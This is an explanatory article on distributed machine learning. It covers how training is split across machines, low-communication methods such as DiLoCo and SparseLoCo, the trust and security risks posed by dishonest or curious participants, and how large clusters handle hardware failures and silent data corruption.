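# Distributed machine learning over networks: how it works and its trust and security risks

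## What is distributed machine learning, and whom must its users trust?

Distributed machine learning means training one model on many computers that exchange messages over a network. The computers may all be in one building and belong to one company, or they may be servers at a few dozen hospitals, thousands of phones charging overnight, or home computers whose owners have never met. The arithmetic is nearly the same in all these cases, but whom users must trust depends on who owns the computers and who can read, alter or delay the messages between them.

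### One step of training, alone and together

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model, for instance, takes a piece of text and uses its parameters to calculate how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Training starts with nearly random parameters and adjusts them using examples to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's error on an example.

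The gradient shows how. It is a list with one entry for every parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A small move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data before every move would take far too long, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent: draw a random batch of examples, compute the gradient for that batch only, move, and draw again. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on clusters from the company Hugging Face, divides the step into a forward pass, which runs the batch through the model, a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and an update of the parameters. Write w for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the move. Then one step is

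w ← w − η · g

Now let n participants each hold a copy of the same w and draw their own batches, all of one size. Participant i computes a gradient gᵢ, and the step becomes

w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, averaging the participants' gradients gives the same step, apart from rounding, that a single machine would take after processing all n batches itself. If three participants compute gradients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for a parameter, the average is 0.4, and at a learning rate of 0.1 all three copies lower that parameter by 0.04. The copies stay identical, and the next round can start. The formula gives each gradient a weight of 1/n and includes no check that the participant computed it from real data.

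### Why split the work at all

Training is usually distributed because of the model's size, and memory is the first limit it reaches. According to the *Playbook*, each parameter takes 4 bytes in ordinary precision and its gradient takes another 4. Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent, keeps two running averages that take 8 more. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes before it processes any text, while an H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for training, has 80. A model with 405 billion parameters needs 6,480 gigabytes, which is all the memory of 81 H100s.

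Every training run of a leading language model now uses many processors, and holding the model is the smaller part of their work. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3 405B, which was trained on 16,384 H100s. Electricity has also become a limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest runs of that time at well above 100 megawatts. That much power is hard to find in one place, and some companies had already begun to combine several data centres.

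The other reason to distribute training is that the data may have to stay where it is. Hospitals may not be free to share their patient records, or banks their customers' transactions, and few people would want a company to collect everything they type on their phones. The model then has to be sent to where the data is kept and trained there.

### Three ways to connect the participants

In the simplest arrangement, described in the textbook chapter *Parameter Servers*, each machine computes a gradient on its own batch of data and sends it to a central server, which adds up the gradients, updates the parameters and sends the new ones back. Whoever runs the server can read every update and see who sent it, unless cryptography hides this information. The server is also a bottleneck, because the time it needs to collect the gradients grows in proportion to the number of machines sending them.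 Engineers avoid this by splitting the parameters among several servers.

All-reduce combines the machines' gradients without a server. *Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (2025) defines it as an operation in which every machine starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the combination of all the lists, usually their sum. In the common ring version, the machines cut their gradients into as many pieces as there are machines. Each piece starts at a different point on the ring, and each machine adds its own values before passing the piece on. This keeps all the links busy at once, so the total time hardly grows as the ring gets longer. A second lap gives every machine the finished sums. No machine collects all the individual gradients, but each receives one piece of its neighbour's gradient before anything has been added to it, along with partial sums of the rest, and each could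 alter what it forwards.

Peer-to-peer training has no single current model, only many copies that gradually come to agree. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a network in which each participant is linked to only a few others. Each takes a gradient step on its own copy of the model, then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours. Participants see their neighbours' parameters, but nobody sees everyone's. Somebody still has to choose the model and the training method, and find out what went wrong when training fails. The paper points out that such a network may therefore still have a central authority, even though a diagram of the network does not show one.

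### Two ways to divide the work

Everything so far has assumed data parallelism, in which each participant holds the whole model and works on different data. Participants send either gradients or the parameter changes from several local steps. The method fails when the model does not fit on one participant's machine.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model instead. Each participant takes a stage, which is a few consecutive layers of the neural network. The first stage processes the training text and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the second, and so on to the last stage, which computes the loss by comparing the output with the correct answer. Gradients with respect to those activations then travel back through the stages, and each stage uses them to compute the gradient for its own parameters. Large runs combine pipeline and data parallelism by assigning several participants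 to each stage. They often add tensor parallelism, which splits single layers, but the survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) finds that it needs too much communication to be of much use between distant machines.

How the work is divided affects what a participant can see and corrupt. In data parallelism, a bad gradient is averaged with the others before it affects anyone. In a pipeline, each stage's output is the next stage's input, so a bad result directly affects the next stage. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the error can grow as it passes through the pipeline and become noticeable only several stages later, where an honest participant may be suspected. The paper's defence assumes that the first and last stages are honest, because they handle the data and the loss. A pipeline also halts if every machine on one stage is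 lost, as *FailBench* (2026), a study of faults in distributed training, notes. However, no participant in a pipeline needs to hold the complete model, which matters to anyone who wants to keep it from being copied.

### Who owns the machines

Security engineers judge a computer system by its confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) applies these properties to AI. In rough terms, confidentiality in training means that private data, and the model if it is secret, stay hidden from people with no right to them; integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, the updates or the resulting model; and availability means that training keeps going at a useful speed. How much each property depends on other people behaving well varies across three main settings.

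In a single-owner cluster, one organisation owns or rents all the machines, chooses the software and decides who may log in. The machines may be at more than one site. Kryś and colleagues put xAI's Grok 3, which trained at one site, in the same category as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which trained at several, because a single company controlled each. The owner has to trust its staff and suppliers, but it does not expect its own processors to send deliberately falsified results.

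**A group of known members** can train a model together through federated learning, a term Google researchers introduced in 2016. In the typical round that Avent and colleagues describe, a server picks some participants and sends them the current model. They train it on their own data and return updates, which the server averages into a new model. The members may be organisations, usually between 2 and 100 of them, or phones. A round with phones might draw 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of millions or more, and 5% or more of those drawn will drop out before they finish. Phones are "known" only in a loose sense, because the company behind the app knows what software it shipped but the system typically does not track individual devices. Google has trained its Android keyboard this way. Hospitals have used the method on medical records, and banks have used it to detect fraud.

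Members must place a good deal of trust in the server. *DIST-FL* (2026), which proposes a way to secure it, notes that a malicious server can tamper with the training or infer members' private data. Avent and colleagues distinguish this case from the "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the procedure while its operator reads whatever arrives. They make the same distinction for members. A member sees less than the server because it receives only what the server sends it in the rounds it joins, while the server receives messages in every round.

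The 2019 definition of federated learning required raw data to stay with their owners, but this is no longer always the case. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for the keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data to trusted hardware. This hardware consists of processors that isolate a computation from the machine's owner and can prove which program they run. Google now defines federated learning by the control that participants keep over their data, wherever the data are. Outsiders can now inspect the list of programs that may process the uploads, but users must also rely on the security of chips from AMD and Intel. An earlier paper by Avent and colleagues, including Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage, who also helped build the new system, called sending raw examples to such hardware "strongly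 dispreferred" because a hardware failure would expose far more than if phones had sent only gradients.

In an **open run**, anyone with a suitable machine may join. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained over the internet without having to trust one another. *Agora* describes an open run by the company Pluralis Research in which contributors supplied 330 machines. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator neither owns nor supervises the machines, and that an unknown participant may be weak, unreliable or hostile.

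However, "open" describes only who may take part, and Pluralis remained in charge of its run. It ran a service that tested each applicant's hardware and software, issued credentials and assigned the applicant to a stage. Only the company's own machines computed the averages, and the company kept the first and last stages. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised, and Avraham and colleagues say that their Pluralis run was not fully decentralised either. Contributors still had to trust Pluralis, and the company had to accept contributors it did not know.

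The table sets out who has to behave well for each property to hold, if nobody adds further defences.

| Setting | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster with one owner | The owner's staff, and the cloud company if the owner rents | The same people, and the suppliers of hardware and software | The owner or the cloud company |
| Federated learning | Whoever runs the server; to a lesser degree the other members, who receive the model | The server and every member, since each update enters the average | The server; single members can drop out |
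| Open run | Anyone who joins, for whatever passes through their machine | The operator and every stranger it admits | The operator, and enough strangers at every stage |

The confidentiality column matters less for open runs than for runs that train on private data, such as hospital records. Pluralis trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text, and the Covenant team released its model for anyone to download.

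### Four sources of trouble

Some failures are accidental, and these occur in all three settings. Processors break, links drop messages and phones run out of battery. The more machines a training run uses, the more often one of them will fail.

Outsiders take no part in the training but can reach the network. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, write that outsiders may listen to the traffic, alter it, or record messages and resend them later. Encryption and authentication are the natural defenses, but they help little against the next group, dishonest participants, who hold valid credentials. A dishonest participant can send false updates, claim credit for work it has not done, or pose as many participants at once. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether from malice or because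 of a fault.

The remaining participants are the curious ones, who compute and send exactly what they should but study what they receive. Checking their updates will not expose them, because the updates are correct. Protecting against them requires limiting what they receive.

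## How can a model be trained over slow and distant links?

A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how long people with such connections would need to train a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. With plain data parallelism, where participants exchange gradients after every step, the answer is about 5,000 years:

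14.8 trillion tokens of text ÷ 63 million tokens per step ≈ 235,000 steps

671 billion parameters × 32 bits × 2 ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

235,000 steps × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 is there because each participant uploads its own gradient and downloads the combined one. The estimate leaves out computing time.

The same exchange is much faster inside a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, an NVIDIA rack of 72 GPUs has 72 network ports that each carry 400 gigabits per second. Their combined 28.8 terabits per second is 480,000 times the speed of the home connection, so the exchange takes about a second and a half instead of 8 days. To train over slow links, researchers have had to make fewer exchanges, send fewer bits in each, and keep the processors busy while the bits travel.

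### Many local steps between exchanges

The oldest remedy is for participants to communicate less often. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to federated averaging, a 2017 method in which each participant takes many training steps on its own copy of the model before the copies are averaged. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models as DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication".

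A round of DiLoCo starts with every participant holding the same parameters w. Participant i takes H steps on its own data, usually with Adam, and ends up with parameters wᵢ. It then sends the difference Δᵢ = w − wᵢ, the pseudo-gradient. The participants average these differences into Δ and update the shared model with momentum:

m ← β · m + Δ

w ← w − α · (Δ + β · m)

m is a fading sum of earlier averages, so the model keeps moving in directions that successive rounds have in common. The number β, often 0.9, sets how slowly old rounds fade, and α sets how far the model moves. Momentum matters a good deal. When Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) removed it from the training of a 512-million-parameter model in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, the final loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87.

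Unlike plain data parallelism, DiLoCo does not reproduce the steps of a single large machine. After the first local step, the copies of the model differ, so each participant computes its later gradients for a slightly different model, and the copies drift apart until the next exchange. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the drift is worse when participants hold different kinds of data. People who train language models on web text can avoid this extra drift by giving every participant a similar portion of the text, but hospitals with different patients can't do the same with their data.

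Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo tolerates up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. That alone would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently as the number of participants grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models of many sizes on a fixed amount of text with 1, 2, 4 and 8 participants. At 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.317 with one participant and 2.351 with eight, against 2.326 for plain data parallelism. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even these small differences take a lot of extra compute to make up. Epoch AI calculates that going from one participant to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would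 need about six times the compute of a centralised one, though this extrapolates far beyond the eight participants tested.

DiLoCo's loss gets closer to that of plain data parallelism as models get larger. With eight participants, Charles and colleagues measured a loss 3.9% higher than plain data parallelism's at 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two participants did slightly better than plain data parallelism.

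Less frequent exchanges reduce the total number of bits by a factor of H, but in basic DiLoCo everyone still stops computing while the whole model crosses the link at once. Charles and colleagues simulated a 671-billion-parameter model to find the bandwidth that would keep its processors computing 95% of the time. Plain data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with 100 local steps needed 72 gigabits per second, still more than a thousand times what the home connection offers.

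### Fewer bits in each exchange

Participants can also make each message smaller through quantisation, which means rounding every number so that it takes fewer bits. Douillard and colleagues sent each entry of the pseudo-gradient in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which conveys little more than the nearest power of two. Receivers added the entries in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from accumulating, and the models were as good as without quantisation. Using fewer than 4 bits is harder. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports that, on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, 2 bits by 32% and 1 bit by 83%.

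Sparsification means sending only some of the entries, usually the largest. Douillard and colleagues tried this on DiLoCo and found it clearly worse than rounding, above all when they chose the entries at random. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that momentum is to blame, because it preserves the few large entries that arrive and lets them dominate later updates. Their own method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum and has each participant keep a private record eᵢ of everything it has not yet sent. This is error feedback. After its local steps, participant i computes

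aᵢ = β · eᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top-k(aᵢ))

eᵢ ← aᵢ − sᵢ

and everyone then updates the shared model:

w ← w − α · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Top-k keeps the k entries that are furthest from zero, and Q rounds them. The participant sends sᵢ and carries the rest over to the next round. Suppose a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.01 in every round, too small to be among the top k. With β at 0.95, its entry in aᵢ climbs towards 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.2, twenty times as large, and may become big enough to send along the way. The record therefore works much like momentum, which also adds up what successive rounds have in common. It also allows coarser rounding. Sarfi and colleagues got the same loss with 2 bits as with 32, although 1 bit still gave a much worse one.

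*Covenant-72B* gives the settings for a full-scale run. The participants divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent 64 entries from each. An entry took 2 bits for its value, plus 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are enough to number 4,096 places:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits sent

4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits in the full block

131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Most of the message therefore consists of positions. A more efficient encoding could in theory reduce each position to about 7.4 bits, but the team found that it took too much extra work. The compression ratio would be 73 if measured against 16-bit gradients.

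With 30 local steps per exchange, the combined saving rises to a factor of about 4,400. For the 671-billion-parameter model on a home connection, one upload would take 41 minutes instead of four days, and all the uploads in the run would take about seven months.

Downloads shrink much less than uploads. In all-reduce, machines add numbers together as they pass them on, so each participant receives about the same amount of data however many take part. SparseLoCo's participants pick different positions in the update to send, and in this run each participant downloaded everyone else's message separately. With 20 participants, those messages added up to about a seventh of the size of one full 32-bit update.

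The run's reported timings need care for the same reason. *Covenant-72B* reports 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of computing, with uploads limited to 110 megabits per second and downloads to 500. But at the stated compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, uploading one update would take over two minutes, and downloading 20 would take about ten minutes. The timings would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, but participants would then have needed connections eight times as fast as stated.

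To test how the compression affects model quality, Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-parameter model with 50 local steps per exchange, varying the number of participants and the share of entries sent. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better.

| Method | Share of entries sent | 8 participants | 16 participants | 32 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
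| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| SparseLoCo | 6.25% | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo | 25% | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.02 |

SparseLoCo can beat DiLoCo while sending far less. Sending more does not always help, because a participant that sends nearly everything has almost nothing left in its record to act as momentum. But in this experiment, SparseLoCo did worse than DiLoCo when it sent 64 of every 4,096 entries (1.56%), and better when it sent 6.25%, a compression ratio of about 37. The 146-fold saving therefore probably reduces quality somewhat, though perhaps less in a model of 72 billion parameters than in one of 512 million.

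### Computing while the update travels

Participants can also keep training during an exchange. In Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues divide the model into fragments of three layers and send one fragment at a time, on a staggered schedule. This cuts peak traffic by a factor of eight for a 24-layer model. Participants take one or more further training steps before the combined fragment arrives, then blend it with their own current version.

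The researchers combined fragments, overlap and 4-bit rounding to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens. The model reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with plain data parallelism, but training exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. They estimated that training over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take just under 9 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for plain data parallelism. The experiment used only two groups of machines.

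Overlapping communication with training means that updates arrive late, after the model has already changed. Douillard and colleagues found little harm from delays of up to ten steps but recommend no more than five. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training with a five-step overlap broke down after about 900 steps when the model was not divided into fragments, and after about 500 with the Streaming DiLoCo settings. The researchers concluded that the fragments are crucial for stability as well as for saving bandwidth. Long delays are hard to rule out on public networks, and Luo and colleagues warn that variations in internet traffic alone can delay a message by several seconds.

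### Between the stages of a pipeline

Everything above concerns data parallelism. In a pipeline, local steps cannot remove the main traffic, because each stage needs the previous stage's activations for every batch. In a model as wide as Covenant-72B, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a 60-megabit-per-second link could carry the activations for about 460 tokens per second, and training takes trillions of tokens.

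Communication takes up a somewhat smaller share of training time in larger models, because the traffic between stages grows in proportion to layer width but the computation grows with its square. Pluralis also compresses the activations. It trains the model so that each layer's output stays within a small subspace and can be described by far fewer numbers, and the sender transmits only those. Epoch AI puts the reduction at up to a hundredfold, and Pluralis has used the technique to train a model of 8 billion parameters.

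*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines these methods by applying SparseLoCo to each stage separately, so participants working on the same stage exchange compressed pseudo-gradients for their own layers only.

### One company, several sites

A company that wants more electricity than one site can supply may not need any of these approximations, because it can buy faster links. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical training run drawing 10 gigawatts, about as much as all the NVIDIA AI chips installed by the end of 2024 would draw. Its data centres would sit near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre would connect them. Together they would train a model of 72 trillion parameters in 100 days using plain data parallelism.

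A run of that size can use very large batches, here 1.1 billion tokens, so each step takes nearly 5 seconds. The study allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, so the exchange can finish in time if neighbouring sites have links of 6 petabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. In the worst case the run would take five days longer.

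Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power there, because long links add points of failure and every extra site needs its own permits. Some companies have begun to spread training out. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

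Google has since shown that a company can also train a model over ordinary links. In its 2026 system, Decoupled DiLoCo, groups of chips train separately and exchange one of 24 fragments of the model at each step through a central server, without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning to use conventional methods would have reserved more bandwidth in advance.

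In the team's simulations, keeping the processors in eight data centres busy 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model required 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth with plain data parallelism, 3.3 with Decoupled DiLoCo, and 0.84 when the updates were also rounded to 4 bits. In real training runs, models of up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well on tests as conventionally trained ones, though they were small compared with Llama 3 405B.

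### Fewer messages, each with more influence

Exchanging updates less often also changes what a dishonest participant can do. With 30 local steps per exchange, the DeepSeek-sized run would have about 7,800 exchanges instead of 235,000, and each message would carry the result of 30 steps of training. A false message that gets through would change the model correspondingly more, but the receiver would have minutes rather than seconds to check it.

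Checking a participant's work is harder, however. Under plain data parallelism, someone who has the current model and a participant's batch can recompute the gradient and compare it with the one the participant sent. After 30 local steps, the checker has to repeat all 30, starting from the running averages in the participant's copy of Adam, which the participant does not normally send. With SparseLoCo, the checker also needs the participant's private record of unsent changes, which depends on every earlier round. Two honest participants who start from the same model and process the same data can therefore send different messages. The validator in *Covenant-72B* tests whether an update lowers the loss on samples of text, without repeating the training.

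Comparing participants with one another is not much easier. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that honest pseudo-gradients are almost at right angles to each other when treated as arrows in a space with one dimension per parameter. Their average is therefore much shorter than any one of them, which gives an advantage to participants who collude. Suppose 16 participants send updates of length 1. If 12 are honest and their updates are at right angles, together they contribute √12 / 16, or about 0.22, to the average. If the other four all send the same false update, they contribute 4 / 16, or 0.25, which is more than the honest majority. Limiting the length of each update would not stop them, because their updates are no longer than anyone else's.

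## What happens when machines or links fail by accident?

In ordinary data-parallel training, a step ends only when every participant has delivered its gradient. If one machine fails during an all-reduce, its neighbour on the ring waits for data that never arrives, and soon all the machines are waiting. Standard software fixes the list of participants at the start and cannot drop one during a run. As Avraham and colleagues describe, the exchange stalls until a timer runs out, and then the whole job stops. The operator has to restart it from the last saved copy of the model.

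If a processor fails once every T hours on average, a job on N processors has a failure about every T / N hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3 405B, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That is one every 3.1 hours for the whole job, but only one per GPU in nearly six years. GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the interruptions, and the network caused 42 (35 from switches and cables, 7 from network cards). Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant work by staff, and the job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

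Meta has since published figures for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. The table compares the main causes of unexpected interruptions in the two jobs.

| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Later Meta job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| GPU main memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
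| Devices on the server's internal connections (PCIe) | not listed | 18.0% |
| Software bugs | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Communication timeouts | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5%, including other numerical errors |

The Llama 3 paper attributes 30.1% of unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its own count, 148 of 419, gives 35.3%. Meta attributes the later drop to fixing specific faults and quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

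Other operators see a different mix of failures. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 failed training jobs on one platform, found that hardware faults were the most common cause and that network faults were the most common kind of hardware fault. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour in a run spread over several data centres.

### Slow machines and unstable links

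A crash usually leaves an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that detecting such a failure takes about a minute and locating the cause takes 2 to 15 minutes.

A slow machine, or straggler, is harder to find. The others wait for it at every step, so they all slow down and the problem looks like a slow network. Salpekar and colleagues find the straggler by measuring how long each GPU spends in the all-reduce. Healthy GPUs arrive early and wait, so the GPU with the shortest time is probably the one that arrived last.

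The network itself can also be slow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an earlier finding that congestion and switch failures slowed 40% to 50% of large training jobs, by 15% to 35% on average.

A broken link can freeze a job without producing any message. According to Wan and colleagues, standard communication software times out only after 30 or 60 minutes, so ByteDance treats ten minutes without network traffic as a sign of a fault. Its software then compares what the programs on each machine are doing. If the programs that behave differently all belong to one pipeline, it removes every machine in that pipeline and leaves the exact diagnosis for later.

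Some links "flap", meaning they go down and come back on their own. ByteDance's software therefore waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, before removing a machine for a network fault.

### Wrong numbers without an error

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. The machine still responds on time, so no timeout catches the fault. Its wrong gradient enters the average and changes every participant's copy of the model.

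A broken chip's errors can look just like an attack to the other participants. Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, notes that defences against Byzantine participants apply broadly, so they cover broken chips as well as malicious participants. Broken chips should be easier to deal with, because their errors are not designed to escape detection or coordinated with one another. Wan and colleagues typically find only one faulty machine per incident.

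The loss is a poor warning sign of defective hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that it stayed similar on defective machines while the model's parameters drifted away from the correct ones. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) also found many cases in which the loss looked normal, though in extreme cases it shot up and training collapsed. Salpekar and colleagues traced one incident to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 37 interruptions that Meta attributed to numerical errors came from seven servers, but the investigations took from several hours to several days.

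Testing chips before use catches only some defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment had exposed a quarter of the faults, while 40% appeared only after about a year of use. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many make errors only on particular data. Error-correcting memory does not help, because the errors happen in the arithmetic.

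ByteDance's engineers therefore repeat the computation that went wrong. They split the cluster into two halves, give both the same data and compare the results bit by bit. This works only if healthy machines produce identical bits, which they normally don't, because computers round after every addition and adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digits. So the engineers fix the order of additions, along with every random choice. They first compare only what passes between pipeline stages, which slows the job by 3%. Once they have found the faulty group, training resumes without it while they look for the first wrong number and the GPU that produced it.

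Wan and colleagues give a simpler procedure that finds one bad machine among 24 in two rounds of tests. It numbers the machines 0 to 23 and runs the job separately on six groups of four neighbours. It then regroups the machines by their remainder after division by six and runs the job again. If the group 12, 13, 14, 15 fails in the first round and the group 1, 7, 13, 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. The method works only if the fault appears in both rounds, and some faults are very rare. Zheng and colleagues found some GPUs that went wrong in every replay and others that did so about once in 100 million.

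Constant monitoring now adds little enough overhead to be used in production. Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a system at ByteDance that monitors training for signs of corruption and runs a stricter check when it finds one. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs, and it slowed training by 0.86%. At that rate, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have an incident about every five days, not counting any that the system missed.

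A more thorough method is to run every operation twice. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) does this partly in idle GPU time, with an overhead of 3% to 14%, but its tests used no more than 32 GPUs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects only the most vulnerable calculations, with an overhead of 1.65% to 6.76%. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that checks for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step when it finds one. Tests of the last two methods used models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

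### Restarting from a saved copy

Training jobs usually recover from a crash by loading a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training data. The machines then repeat the steps they had completed since the checkpoint was saved. If a job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, the machines repeat about 17 minutes of work on average after a failure, on top of the time taken to restart.

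ByteDance can save a checkpoint at every step using less than 0.9% of its training time. Each machine keeps a copy of its share of the checkpoint in its own memory and sends another to a partner while the network is idle. The partner belongs to a different pipeline, so removing a whole pipeline does not destroy both copies. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training. Checkpoints are less helpful against silent corruption, because the saved copy may already contain the error.

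A restart also requires replacements for the broken machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) trained a model on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, kept four more servers as spares, and had hardware problems almost every week. ByteDance estimates how many machines are likely to fail at once and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases. The spares have their software loaded and are ready to join, but they do no training while they wait. Without spares, Meta could wait up to five minutes for its internal cloud to supply new machines.

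Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds to reconnect 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000. A complete restart at the larger size took up to ten minutes. They put the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, so ten-minute restarts would leave 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%.

That failure rate looks high compared with that of Meta's smaller job, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the smaller job's rate, 100,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would have an interruption about every 50 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, 80% of the time would be left for training.

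### Continuing without the missing machines

Meta's new system divides the cluster into 10 to 20 replicas, each of which holds the whole model on thousands of GPUs. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the others continue with a smaller batch. The system treats a GPU as lost after 60 seconds, about the time three training steps take. A shorter timeout could eject machines that are only slow, and a longer one would keep the healthy replicas waiting.

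The returning replica has to catch up with a model that keeps changing. While the others compute step n, it copies their state from the end of step n − 1. It then contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce, receives the sum of the others' gradients and finishes step n with the same model as the others.

In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. They found no significant harm to the model, but they checked for harm with only 256 GPUs.

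Google's Decoupled DiLoCo also accepts late updates. The central server waits for updates from a minimum number of groups of chips, called a quorum, then waits a little longer for others if there is time to spare. It then combines the updates it has received, giving more weight to those from groups that have processed more text. A group that misses the deadline continues training and can contribute to a later round.

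The short extra wait matters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares three settings for a 2-billion-parameter model trained by eight groups, some with faster chips than others.

| Rule for the server | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one group | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one group, plus a short extra wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

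The team also simulated failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips. If each chip fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds. Conventional training did useful work 27% of the time, or 58% if it could continue on fewer chips after a failure. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups reached 88%. Models with 5 billion parameters trained under these simulated failures scored almost the same on text, with 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 for the better conventional method.

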